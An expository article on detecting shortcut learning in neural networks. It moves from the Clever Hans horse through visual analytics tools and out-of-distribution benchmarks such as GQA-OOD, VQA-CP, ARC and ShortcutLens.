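# Detecting learned shortcuts and testing reasoning in deep networks with visual analytics

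## What a learned shortcut is and what visual analytics does

A learned shortcut is a decision rule that a neural network picks up in training and that works only as long as some incidental pattern in the training data continues to hold. Visual analytics combines computation with linked interactive displays so that a person can explore a large dataset or the inside of a model. Model builders use it to look for shortcuts and to check whether a network carries out the steps its task requires. The problem is much older than neural networks and is often called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse.

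Clever Hans was a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof, and he seemed able to read, keep track of the calendar and recognise musical notes. A commission looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst published the explanation in 1907. In *Clever Hans*, he describes showing the horse numerals on cards, sometimes so that nobody present could see the card. Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of 49 when nobody knew it. In trials with large blinders, he was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner, and in two of 35 trials when he could not. Hans was responding to the questioner's head movements. Questioners leaned forward slightly after asking, and he began to tap. At the right count they involuntarily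 gave a tiny upward jerk of the head, and he stopped.

The test was easy to get wrong. Von Osten first supplied blinders so small that in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether the horse had looked around them. Hans was right in 72% of those doubtful trials. Because von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans could not see the questioner, Hans got a little over half of his "unseen" answers right, and one would have concluded that he needed no visual cue.

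### Decision rules and the tests they pass

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) defined shortcuts in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, and later work has built on their definition. Every network implements a decision rule that maps inputs to outputs, and they sort the possible rules into nested sets. The largest set contains all rules, most of them useless. The next contains the rules that fit the training data. Some of these overfit, meaning they fail on new examples from the same source, and the rules that succeed on those examples form a smaller set. The smallest set contains the rules that also pass an out-of-distribution test, which uses data whose regularities differ from those of the training data. A shortcut is a rule that succeeds on new examples from the same source but fails the out-of-distribution test, while the intended solution passes both tests.

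Their demonstration uses pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple three-layer network trained on them sorts new pictures with the same layout very well, but drops to random guessing when the objects appear elsewhere, because it learned location. At least two other rules would have fitted the same training data: one based on shape, which is what people expect, and one that counts white pixels, because the moons are smaller than the stars. A test with randomised sizes would make the pixel-counting rule fail, but the location rule could still work. So an out-of-distribution test can detect or rule out only shortcuts that rely on a pattern the test breaks.

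Suppose a training set contains 100 questions about the colour of a banana, and 90 of the bananas are yellow and 10 are green. One model always answers "yellow". Another reads the colour from the image and is right nine times in ten for both yellow and green bananas.

| Test data | Always "yellow" | Reads the colour |
|---|---|---|
| 90% yellow, 10% green | 90% correct | 90% correct |
| Half yellow, half green | 50% correct | 90% correct |
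| Green only | 0% correct | 90% correct |

The two models are equally accurate on data like the training data. If the second model were slightly worse at reading colours, say 88% reliable, a builder who chose between them by accuracy would keep the one that never uses the image. This example expands on one in *VisQA* (Jaunet, Kervadec and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a tool for inspecting networks that answer questions about pictures.

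Geirhos and colleagues describe a real case of the same pattern, in which a network detected pneumonia in X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's rate of the disease. The token is a spurious feature, meaning it correlates with the label in the data but isn't part of the task.

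### The intended task, and some overlapping terms

Whether a rule is a shortcut depends on what somebody wants from the model. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann and colleagues (2024) give the example of a network that must sort bird photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so the network can score well by classifying the background. This is a shortcut if the task is to recognise the bird, but if the task is to classify by habitat, the background is the proper evidence and the bird's features are spurious. The pictures and labels could be identical in both cases. Geirhos and colleagues likewise place the intended solution "in the eye of the beholder", although they add that people often have clear expectations. A program therefore cannot determine which features are spurious from the data alone, and someone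 has to specify the task.

The terminology is untidy, and several terms refer to different things. Steinmann and colleagues define a spurious correlation as a property of the data, in which a feature irrelevant to the task occurs together with the label. A shortcut arises when a model relies on such a correlation, so it is a property of the model. A dataset may therefore contain spurious correlations that a given network does not use. A correlation of any strength can be spurious, and a perfect one is the worst case because no example in the data contradicts the shortcut.

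Steinmann and colleagues also separate correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection creates. Waterbirds, for example, live near water. If only the pictures of waterbirds carried a photographer's signature, that correlation would be an accident of sampling. Better sampling would remove it, but waterbirds would still tend to appear near water.

In causal analysis, "confounder" strictly means a common cause of two things. On one reading of the bird example, the confounder is the bird's characteristics, which determine both where it lives and which class it belongs to. They make water and label go together although neither causes the other. Much of the machine-learning literature instead uses the word for the spurious feature itself. Steinmann and colleagues advise against this, so far without much effect. For example, Delzer and Bender (2026) count watermarks among their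 confounders in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*.

Simplicity bias partly explains why shortcuts arise. When several features predict the label, training tends to favour the simple ones, such as a background texture or a colour cast. But networks sometimes learn a shortcut that is no easier than the intended rule. Steinmann and colleagues point to noise as another factor. If the relevant feature is noisier than the spurious one, the spurious one may predict the label better, as with the banana model that reads colours at 88%. The Clever Hans effect is the resulting behaviour, in which a model scores well while the cue is present and much worse once it changes or disappears. Delzer and Bender complain that researchers working under these various names still mostly cite work from their own community.

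### Reasoning, and the cases in between

If a shortcut is the wrong way to reach an answer, it helps to define the right way, reasoning. The usual definition in visual question answering, the task of answering a question in ordinary language about an image, goes back to Bottou (2011). In *From Machine Learning to Machine Reasoning*, he proposed that reasoning could mean "algebraically manipulating previously acquired knowledge in order to answer a new question". Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020), in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, adapted this to images, with words and visual objects as the things to manipulate. "Algebraically" means that operations are composed, so the result of one becomes the input of the next. To give the colour of the fruit to the left of the cup, a system must find the cup, move left, find the fruit and read its colour. A system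 that has those operations can combine them in a different order to answer a question that never came up in training.

Jaunet and colleagues concede that reasoning is difficult to define exactly, and interpret it as the opposite of exploiting spurious biases in the training data. This contrast is useful but does not cover every case, as an example from their own paper shows. They asked a model whether the knife was in the top part of a photo. The knife was at the bottom, but the model's output was "yes", with more than 95% confidence. A bias towards the most common answer cannot explain this, because "no" is the correct answer to 67% of similar questions in the dataset. The error came from a separate detector, which supplies the list of objects the model works from and had missed the knife.

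That kind of error is a failure of vision, and it needs a different fix from a failure of reasoning. *How Transferable are Reasoning Patterns in VQA?* (Kervadec, Jaunet and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary models with models that received the correct objects from human annotation. The models given the correct objects did significantly better on questions whose correct answer is rare. Some apparent bias may therefore start as poor vision, because a model with no usable evidence about the image can rely on little except the statistics of the answers.

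A model can also guess without following any stable pattern, or combine a sound step with an unsound one. A network that correctly finds the banana in a picture but then outputs the usual colour of bananas has done half of the task. Bottou's definition of reasoning is broad enough to include such mixtures. When engineers build a system that reads a page of text by joining a character segmenter, a character recogniser and a language model, he counts that as a rudimentary form of reasoning, and he sees a continuous path from there to logical inference. On that view, there is no sharp line between reasoning and pattern matching for a test to find.

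Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues account for this by labelling a model's answers "reason", "bias" or "other/unknown". The first two labels depend on how common the given answer and the correct answer are, and the labels are estimates from indirect evidence. A correct "yellow" for a yellow banana is labelled "other/unknown" because both models in the table above would have given that answer.

### Networks, attention and heatmaps

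A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations, arranged in layers, with many adjustable weights. Training runs examples through the network, measures the error of the output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. As Steinmann and colleagues note, this procedure does not specify how the network should arrive at the answer, so a shortcut that lowers the error is as acceptable as the intended rule.

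The transformer is the type of network behind most current language models and many image models. It represents each input item, such as a word or an object in a picture, as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Layer by layer it updates these vectors so that each comes to carry information about the others. Attention heads do the mixing. A head uses trained weights to compute a query vector *q* for each item that it updates, and a key vector *k* and a value vector *v* for each item that it draws on. It then compares the query of item *i* with the key of every item *j*:

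α(*i*,*j*) = exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ₘ / √*d*)

Here *d* is the number of components in each query and key vector, and the sum runs over all the items *m* that the head draws on. The weights α for one item are positive and add up to 1. The head's output for item *i* is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose the word "banana" in a question is compared with a banana, a bowl and a table in an image, and the scaled scores are 2, 0 and 0. The weights are then about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the updated vector for the word takes most of its new content from the banana in the image.

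The full table of these weights is the head's attention map for that input. A transformer has several heads in each layer, and even the small model that Jaunet and colleagues examined computes 136 attention maps for each question. Their working hypothesis is that one can see in these maps whether a model is reasoning. This needs to be checked case by case, because a large weight means that a head passed on much of one item's value vector, but later layers may not use it.

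A heatmap shows how much each part of the input contributed to the output. An attribution method calculates a score for every input feature, usually every pixel in an image, and a display overlays the scores on the picture as colours. Attention maps are easy to confuse with these heatmaps because they often use similar colours, but they show internal mixing weights rather than contributions to the output.

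Heatmaps are good at exposing a spurious feature that has its own location in the image, such as a hospital token or a copyright tag in a corner. They help less when the right and wrong rules depend on the same pixels. A heatmap could centre on a banana whether the network detects the banana's colour or just recognises a banana and outputs "yellow" whatever its colour.

### Working with the displays

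All of these methods produce more material than anyone can read through, and visual analytics helps organise the search. In *State of the Art of Visual Analytics for eXplainable Deep Learning*, La Rosa, Blasilli and colleagues (2023) collected 67 papers that propose visual analytics tools for deep learning. Jaunet and colleagues describe a workflow that follows an old maxim of interface design: give an overview first, then let the user zoom and filter, then supply details on demand. They add a way to test an idea on the running model.

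With the banana data, the overview would already separate the two models, which both have an accuracy of 90%. Grouping the results by colour shows that the model that always outputs "yellow" gets all 90 yellow bananas right and none of the 10 green ones, while the model that reads colours gets 81 of the 90 yellow bananas and 9 of the 10 green ones right. This breakdown is available only because somebody thought to group by colour. Interactive tools are useful here because they let the builder regroup the examples by question, object or background until the errors concentrate in one group.

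Filtering then leaves the ten green bananas. The builder opens the details for one of them: the image, the detected objects, the scores of the competing answers, the heatmap and perhaps some attention maps. If the detector missed the banana, the fault lies in the detector, as it did with the knife. Otherwise, the builder may hypothesize that the output depends on the question alone.

So far that is an interpretation, and people tend to read too much into such displays. Geirhos and colleagues warn against the tacit assumption that a system that performs like a human must also work like one. They recommend that researchers credit a network with a high-level ability only when a shortcut cannot adequately explain the result. The builder can test the interpretation as Pfungst did, by changing the suspected cue and keeping everything else the same. This could mean recolouring the banana and repeating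 the question, or keeping the picture and asking about another fruit. If the answer stays "yellow" for a green, a red and a blue banana, a fair test has failed to refute the hypothesis. If the answer changes to match the colour, the hypothesis is wrong and the builder goes back to searching the filtered examples.

To find out how common the fault is, the builder has to make the same change across the whole dataset, not just to the banana example, and count how many answers stay the same when they should change.

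## Testing for shortcuts through a model's answers

Counts of this kind need only a model's inputs and outputs, so a builder can make them even when a company keeps the network's weights private. Builders who use visual tools need these counts too, because a heatmap may suggest that a network uses the wrong part of an image but can't establish that this changes its answers. To make the counts, the builder picks a regularity that the model might be exploiting, finds or makes inputs on which that regularity leads to a wrong answer, and compares accuracy on those inputs with accuracy on the rest.

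### Rare and common answers

A rule that outputs the usual answer fails whenever the correct answer is unusual, so the easiest place to find such inputs is the dataset itself. Kervadec and colleagues used this to build the benchmark GQA-OOD ("out-of-distribution") from GQA, a set of about 1.7 million questions that a program generated from detailed annotations of real photographs. They kept GQA's training questions unchanged and re-sorted its validation and test questions.

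First they grouped the questions using GQA's annotations, which already assign each question to a group by its type and the thing it is about. "What colour is this rose?" and "What colour is this violet?" therefore belong to different groups. The validation data has about 132,000 questions in 37,000 groups.

Next they kept only the groups in which some answers are much more common than others. They measured this with normalised entropy:

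ē = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ / log *d*

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of questions in the group with answer *i*, and *d* is the number of possible answers. The value is 1 when all answers are equally common and 0 when only one occurs. Groups stay in the benchmark if ē is below 0.9. In a group with two possible answers, the more common one must therefore account for more than about 68% of the questions.

Then they split the answers in each remaining group into a "head" and a "tail". An answer is in the tail if the number of questions with that answer is at most α times the group's average per answer, where α = 1.2. Otherwise, it is in the head. Suppose a group has 100 questions about roses, and the answers are 60 red, 20 white, 15 pink and 5 blue. Its normalised entropy is about 0.77, so the group stays. The average is 25 questions per answer and the cut-off is 30, so red is in the head and the other three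 colours are in the tail. This definition of "rare" is broad, and 1,063 of the 2,796 questions in the test set have a tail answer.

Finally they calculated accuracy separately for the two parts, and the gap between them:

Δ = (head accuracy − tail accuracy) / tail accuracy

Tail accuracy is accuracy on questions with rare answers. The table gives results for seven models, all from 2021 or earlier. Question Prior outputs the most common training answer for the question's group, and LSTM is a network that receives only the question. The other five use both the question and the image. LXMERT, the strongest, is a transformer that its developers first trained on around nine million image-text pairs.

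| Model | Uses the image | All answers (%) | Rare (%) | Common (%) | Gap Δ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question Prior | no | 21.6 | 17.8 | 24.1 | 35.4 |
| LSTM | no | 30.7 | 24.0 | 34.8 | 45.0 |
| BUTD | yes | 46.4 | 42.1 | 49.1 | 16.6 |
| MCAN | yes | 50.8 | 46.5 | 53.4 | 14.8 |
| BAN4 | yes | 50.2 | 47.2 | 51.9 | 9.9 |
| MMN | yes | 52.7 | 48.0 | 55.5 | 15.6 |
| LXMERT | yes | 54.6 | 49.8 | 57.7 | 15.9 |

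All seven models do worse on rare answers than on common ones, and the gap is widest for the two that don't take the image as input. When the correct answer was rare, LXMERT gave a common one 25% of the time. With a much stricter definition of rare (α = 0.3), this rose to 42%.

To check that the measure picks up bias, Kervadec and colleagues trained BUTD twice, once on a version of GQA with smoothed answer frequencies and once on equally large portions of the raw, more lopsided data. Overall accuracy was similar, at 60.7% with the smoothed data and 59.8% with the raw data. But accuracy on the rarest answers was 24.6% with the smoothed data and 18.3% with the raw data, a relative drop of about a quarter. Someone comparing only overall accuracy would probably have missed this difference.

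The gap can mislead on its own because it is relative to tail accuracy. LXMERT's accuracy is 7.9 percentage points lower on rare answers than on common ones, and Question Prior's is 6.3 points lower, yet Question Prior has more than twice the gap. A model can also narrow the gap by getting worse at common answers, as BUTD did with each of the three bias-reduction methods in the study. RUBi trains an extra branch on the question alone to reduce how much the main network learns to predict answers from the question alone, then removes the branch for testing. BP uses answer frequencies from the training data for the same purpose, and LM adjusts the weight of those frequencies for each example.

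| Version of BUTD | Rare (%) | Common (%) | Gap Δ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 42.1 | 49.1 | 16.6 |
| With RUBi | 35.7 | 40.8 | 14.3 |
| With LM | 32.2 | 35.9 | 11.5 |
| With BP | 30.8 | 34.5 | 12.0 |

Every method narrowed the gap but lowered accuracy on both kinds of answer. When Kervadec and colleagues kept RUBi's question-only branch during testing, rare-answer accuracy rose back to 42.1%. So the methods made the network rely less on answer frequencies without making it better at reading images.

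High accuracy on rare answers is evidence that a model isn't just giving the usual answer for that kind of question, but it is little evidence against other shortcuts. If most of the green bananas in a dataset hang on trees, a network that outputs "green" whenever it detects leaves will do very well on that rare answer without using the banana's colour. Testing it on yellow bananas among leaves, or green ones in a bowl, would expose the shortcut. Dataset builders can also search the data for regularities like this and construct counterexamples. Chance can raise rare-answer accuracy too. Kervadec and colleagues estimate that LXMERT reasons mostly on questions with two possible answers, because it gets many of the rare ones right, but random guessing between two answers would get half of them right.

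A low score is also ambiguous, because the network may have seen too few blue roses to recognise one, or its vision may be poor. In the same study, a model given perfect object descriptions did almost equally well on rare and common answers, which suggests that poor vision can be the cause.

### How random answers beat VQA-CP

An earlier benchmark, VQA-CP (for "changing priors"), had the same purpose but a serious flaw. Its makers started with VQA v2, a dataset of human-written questions about photographs, and sorted the questions into 65 types by their first few words. They then grouped questions with the same type and answer, and randomly assigned each group to training or testing. As a result, an answer that dominates a question type in training tends to be rare in the test, so a network that has only learned to answer "yes" to "Is there a ...?" will fail.

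Unfortunately, the more common an answer is in training, the rarer it tends to be in the test set. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, wrote a program that exploits this. It ignores the image and uses only the first words of the question. For each question type, it counts how often each answer occurs in training, then draws an answer at random, weighting each by the reciprocal of its count.

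If "yes" is correct for 90% of the "Is there a ...?" questions in training but only 10% in the test, the program outputs "no" nine times out of ten and is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. On the real yes/no questions, it scored 83.25%, while the best published method in the comparison scored 72.78%. On questions with a number as the answer, it scored 49.30%, compared with 31.12%. It got only 0.02% of the remaining questions right because they have over a thousand possible answers.

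Teney and colleagues argue that most published methods had benefited from the same artefact as this program, which nobody would use in practice. Some methods penalised whatever answer the question suggested, which works well when the test reverses the training statistics. VQA-CP also has no validation set, so researchers often chose their settings by test score, which favours settings that happen to invert the training answers.

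Researchers usually checked that a method still worked on ordinary data, but they missed the problem because they first retrained the method on VQA v2. That dataset pairs each question with two images that have different answers, which leaves little imbalance to invert. Teney and colleagues instead held out 8,000 of VQA-CP's training questions and tested the same trained model on these and on the test set. When they removed an ordinary BUTD network's top-scoring answer to every question, its accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 43% to 82% on the test set and fell from 79% to 44% on the held-out questions.

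Some of the reported progress may still be real. When Teney and colleagues trained BUTD with a moderate penalty for giving the right answer to a mismatched image, accuracy on open questions rose by two points on the test data and fell by about two on the held-out data. They recommend judging methods on open questions, where blind guessing hardly helps.

GQA-OOD avoids the main pitfalls because it measures one trained model on both rare and common answers and has a separate validation set for choosing settings. GQA-OOD and VQA-CP can give sharply different results for the same method. Kervadec and colleagues list VQA-CP accuracies of 52.0% for LM and 40.1% for plain BUTD, but on GQA-OOD, LM lowered BUTD's accuracy on rare answers by ten points. They also cite a finding that methods that train a network to attend to the image regions people consider relevant did well on VQA-CP, but that random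 regions worked at least as well.

### Taking an input away

The builder can also delete something the task requires and see how much accuracy remains. When the questions are about pictures, the builder usually deletes the picture.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six widely used benchmarks, three general and three medical. They asked the usual questions without the images and did not tell the models that the images were missing. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images. This figure ranged from 60% to 99% across the benchmarks, with the medical ones at the upper end.

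This ratio needs to be compared with what guessing would produce. If a model answers half of a set of four-option questions correctly with the image, guessing without it would still get about 25% right, and the model would appear to keep 50% of its accuracy. Some of the accuracy that remains without the image is therefore luck, although guessing is unlikely to explain a ratio near 99%.

The wording of the prompt affects how well a model answers without an image. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did markedly worse when they told it that there was no image and asked it to guess. Without that instruction, models typically described an image that did not exist and reasoned from the description. Anyone who uses the "please guess" prompt to find questions that don't need an image will therefore miss some.

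Asadi and colleagues also trained a small, three-billion-parameter text-only model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it outperformed every frontier model they tested and beat radiologists by more than ten percent on average. The questions must contain patterns that reveal the answers, which the people who compiled them evidently had not noticed.

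Other benchmark builders have found the same weakness. In *MMGist* (2026), text-only accuracy is 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which requires expert knowledge. According to the paper, sometimes the wording leaves only one plausible answer, and sometimes general knowledge is enough. *DatBench* (2026) ran 27 models without images to find and remove such questions. A filter like this has to allow for luck, because if 27 models guessed independently among four options, about seven would be right. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which presents a Polish benchmark, also tests models with the image and answer options but without the question. Any accuracy above chance must then come from the options or from what is prominent in the picture.

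Deleting an input mainly tests the questions. If accuracy stays high without the image, the questions do not require it, and a good score on them is poor evidence of visual understanding. The model may still use the image when it has one, though. If accuracy drops to chance, the model needs something in the image, but that could be a shortcut. The pneumonia network, for example, would have passed this test even though it used hospital tokens.

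Removing only part of the image gives a finer measurement. Lan and Walter (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, deleted a substantial fraction of the image tokens, the vectors that represent image patches, in open-source models. Scores on a popular hallucination benchmark barely fell. In some cases the answer stayed the same while the model's internal support for it weakened, so accuracy can understate the effect of losing visual evidence.

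### Changing one fact at a time

A careful edit gives more specific evidence than a deletion. Recolouring the banana changes a fact the answer depends on, so the answer should change too. An irrelevant edit should leave the answer unchanged. The test needs both kinds of edit, as a small example shows.

In an example test, the task is to name the colour of the banana in 100 photographs of a yellow banana on a white cloth. Each photograph also has two edited copies, one with the banana recoloured green and one with the cloth recoloured blue. Three rules can be compared on this test. The first always outputs "yellow". The second outputs whichever colour other than white covers most of the picture. The third bases its answer on the colour of the banana and is right nine times in ten.

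| Rule | Original | Green banana | Blue cloth | Right on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yellow" | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Largest patch of colour | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Reads the banana | 90 | 90 | 90 | about 73 |

The constant answer passes the irrelevant edit perfectly, and the patch rule passes the relevant one. The rule that does the task does not have the best score in any single column of edits, and it scores highest only when the builder evaluates all versions of each photograph together. The figure of 73 assumes that this rule's errors are independent (0.9³ ≈ 0.73).

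Real results are rarely this clear. Suppose a network is right on 90 of the originals and 60 of the green bananas, including 55 photographs where it is right on both versions. The builder should look at its answers to the edited versions of the 35 photographs it got right only before the edit. If nearly all are "yellow", the network probably relies on the usual colour of bananas. If they are spread over brown, grey and white, the recolouring may have produced an odd-looking object that the network cannot recognise.

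In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) present ContraSense, a benchmark of 4,698 questions about generated images that contradict common sense, such as a black banana, a cat that towers over a city or a burning ice cube. A language model wrote the scene descriptions and questions, an image generator drew the scenes, and five people removed mismatches and questions that gave away their own answers. The human participants got 96.04% right, while the best closed model tested got about 60%.

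Lin and colleagues report an average drop of around 37% compared with ordinary image tasks. The drop is consistent with models relying on what usually goes together, but it is weaker evidence than a pair of images would be, because the ordinary tasks use different images and questions. The style of the generated images or the difficulty of the questions could account for part of the drop. The human score rules out unreadable images as the explanation.

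The classic test of language models on altered problems is GSM-Symbolic (2024), which generates variants of maths problems from templates. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) cite it in *PotARCin* as evidence that small changes to a problem could cause the models of the time to answer wrongly. Those models have since been superseded, and newer tests of this kind use puzzles that a program can generate in any quantity.

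Many of these puzzles follow the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019. A solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC has simpler puzzles, grouped around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles for these concepts, each with three worked examples and ten test grids. The same rule applies to all ten grids, but incidental properties such as colours and the arrangement of objects can vary.

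The best open-weight model that Mondorf and colleagues tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one of the ten test grids in 93.21% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.17%. They conclude that it often fails to apply an inferred rule consistently. They checked the puzzles by hand for ambiguity, and for 68.88% of them at least one model solved all ten grids, so most of the failures are probably due to the models rather than the puzzles.

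Requiring ten correct grids out of ten is a harsh criterion, though. A solver that has the right rule but slips on one grid in ten, on average, would pass only 35% of the time. The model's average accuracy per grid was 63.48%, and if all puzzles were equally hard and errors were independent, it would have passed only about 1% of them. So it seems to solve some puzzles reliably and others poorly. Separating slips from shortcuts requires checking whether the failed grids share a feature, such as an unusual colour or an extra object.

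A second experiment suggests that a shortage of examples is part of the problem. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on the three worked examples per puzzle, and it solved all ten grids for 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples per puzzle, that share rose to 58.3%. Many partial rules and shortcuts fit three examples, and additional examples rule out more of them.

### Stated rules and intended rules

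Researchers can ask a model to state its rule, rather than infer the rule from a pattern of errors. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, did this with OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on 480 ConceptARC puzzles. For each puzzle, the model had to give both the output grid and a rule in plain English. The researchers sorted the rules by hand as correct and intended, correct for the worked examples but unintended, or incorrect. They compared the results with rules that people had written for an earlier study.

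In one puzzle, the solver should return the colour in the middle of a row. The models received each grid as a table of numbers, with a code from 0 to 9 for each colour. Claude's rule was to find the values that occur least often, sort them, and return the second smallest if there are several, so its result depends on the arbitrary numbering of the colours. The rule still fits all the examples and gives the right answer for the test grid, so a test that checked only answers would have counted it as a success.

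When the grids were presented as text, o3 reached 77.1% accuracy, slightly above the human 73%. In the setting that the researchers analysed in detail, where models could also run Python code, o3 gave an unintended or incorrect rule for about 27% of its correct grids. Gemini did so for the same share, Claude for about 19% and people for about 7%.

When the grids were given as images, o3 with code again had the highest accuracy, at only 29.2%, but 40.0% of its rules were correct and intended. Accuracy here understated how well o3 identified the concept, since it often described the right transformation but failed to produce the correct grid.

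The comparison with people is incomplete because about 19% of the human rules for correct grids were too unclear to classify, and nobody had collected rules for the incorrect ones. People also saw pictures instead of number codes, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might use similar shortcuts if they had to work from the codes. The models' stated rules are useful evidence because they agreed with the grids in over 90% of the cases the researchers examined, but a model could still have found a grid in another way and written a rule to describe it afterwards. When the researchers ran a subset of the puzzles three times, a model's rule got the same label in all three runs only a little over half the time. The percentages therefore describe general tendencies, and a single rule is weak evidence about how a model handles that puzzle.

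*PotARCin* replaces reading the rules with five tasks that a program can score. The model has to write code for the rule, decide which of several examples follow it, produce a new example, repair a faulty one, and work back from an output grid to a possible input. Beger and colleagues tested five models on 400 public ARC puzzles. The proprietary models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) produced the right output grid, the usual measure of success, for 84–89% of the puzzles. The five models passed all five tasks on between 21% and 58% of the puzzles. Claude and Gemini were close in output-grid accuracy, but Gemini was 20.6 percentage points ahead in passing all five tasks. No model passed all five tasks on more than 8% of 50 new handmade puzzles.

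Much of this drop is again arithmetic, because a model that passes each of five tasks 85% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 44% of the time. The models also mostly ran at low reasoning effort, so these figures are not their best. A more informative result is that a model could write correct code for a rule and still fail other tasks on the same puzzle, each of which ran in a fresh conversation without that code. A model that states a rule correctly in one conversation may therefore not apply it in the next. Some of these failures fit a shortcut, while others fit plain unreliability.

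### New tasks and the test harness

Any of these puzzles that are public may have been in the models' training data. A benchmark with hidden tasks removes this possibility. Chollet (2026) presents ARC-AGI-3, which replaces static grids with small interactive environments. The system gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the goal and plan its actions. People could solve every environment, while the frontier systems of March 2026 scored below 1%.

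That result applies only to the systems of that month and the harness they ran in. A harness is the software that passes observations to the model, returns its actions and controls what the model keeps in memory, so every score measures a model together with its harness.

Some developers build a harness specifically for the benchmark. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, lists a system called Tycho on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* with a score of 100.0% on ARC-AGI-3, dated 29 July 2026. Tycho lets a model write an executable description of each game, test it against what has happened so far and use it to plan. But the score is for the public demonstration games, which developers can study while building a harness. The score alone also doesn't show how much the harness contributed and how much the model did. ARC Prize counts a score as verified only if it comes from its own testing process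 on the hidden test set.

A model that scores well on hidden tasks can't simply be recalling the answers, but it may still be using a shortcut that works for every task in the same format. Beger and colleagues report preliminary signs of this on the two earlier versions of ARC, where models seem to have adapted to the standard number codes for colours. A builder could check for such a shortcut in ARC-AGI-3 by changing an environment's colours and symbols, but not its rules, and running the model again in the same harness.

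## Searching datasets and model errors for shortcuts

A builder can change a cue only after suspecting it. When nobody has a cue in mind, a program can search for candidates. It can search the training data for simple patterns that predict the label, or the model's errors for groups of inputs on which the model does badly. Neither search requires access to the network's internals.

### Word patterns in ShortcutLens

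*ShortcutLens* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents a visual tool for searching language datasets for shortcuts, developed with the creators of SpaCE2021, a Chinese dataset for testing spatial reasoning. The creators had taken sentences from novels and essays and randomly swapped words of place, such as "inside" and "outside". Annotators then judged whether each new sentence still made spatial sense ("walking under a train" usually doesn't). Simple models matched human accuracy, which seemed implausible for such a difficult task. To look for shortcuts, the creators read hard sentences that the models had got right, noted suspicious words and counted how often each occurred with each label, but this method would miss any word they didn't think to count.

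ShortcutLens searches a dataset for patterns made of either one word or two words at a fixed distance from each other. A part of speech can stand in for a specific word. For example, the pattern "The", then any one word, then "will" matches "The men will all leave", and a more general version accepts any verb in place of "will". The program lists every pattern in the dataset with its coverage and productivity. Coverage is the number of items that contain the pattern, and productivity is the percentage of those items that carry their most common label.

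Suppose a word occurs in 200 of 1,000 items, and 160 of those 200 have the label "true". Its coverage is 200 and its productivity is 80%. Whether the word is a useful cue depends on how its productivity compares with the label's share of all 1,000 items. If 500 of the 1,000 are true, the word is informative, because only 340 of the 800 items without it (42.5%) are true. If 800 of the 1,000 are true, the share is 80% with or without the word, and a model gains nothing from it.

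The program drops patterns with low coverage or productivity and arranges the rest in a hierarchy of templates, with each general pattern above its more specific versions. It also merges patterns that point to the same label and differ only in their last word, if those words have similar meanings.

The user explores the result in three linked views:

- The statistics view draws each pattern as a circle. Its size represents coverage, an outer ring represents productivity, and its colour represents the label. The user can filter the circles, draw a loop around some of them and see how accurate existing models are on the items they cover and on the remaining items.
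- The template view shows the selected patterns as rows of blocks, one block per word, coloured by part of speech. Expanding a template reveals its more specific versions.
- The instance view lists the sentences that match a pattern, with the matching words highlighted, along with their labels and the models' accuracy on them.

One of SpaCE2021's creators used the tool on his own dataset. Nine models averaged 69.2% accuracy on the test set, where always answering "false" would have scored 54.2%. He searched for patterns with a coverage of at least 100 and a productivity of at least 75%, which left five. The models were about eight points more accurate on the test items these patterns covered than on the whole test set.

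One of the five patterns was a noun followed by "left". It covered 143 items, with a productivity of 87%. The test set had 15 of these items, all with the same label, and the models got 96.3% of them right. The creator concluded that the pattern was inflating the scores. That is plausible, but a model that understood the sentences would also have done well on these items. The test set had no items with the pattern and the other label, which could have separated the two explanations.

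Another pattern was the word "in" next to a number, which has little to do with whether a sentence makes spatial sense. The instance view showed that the pattern arose because the matching test sentences were all variants of the same original sentence, and most had the same label. The creator decided to balance the labels among variants of each sentence in future.

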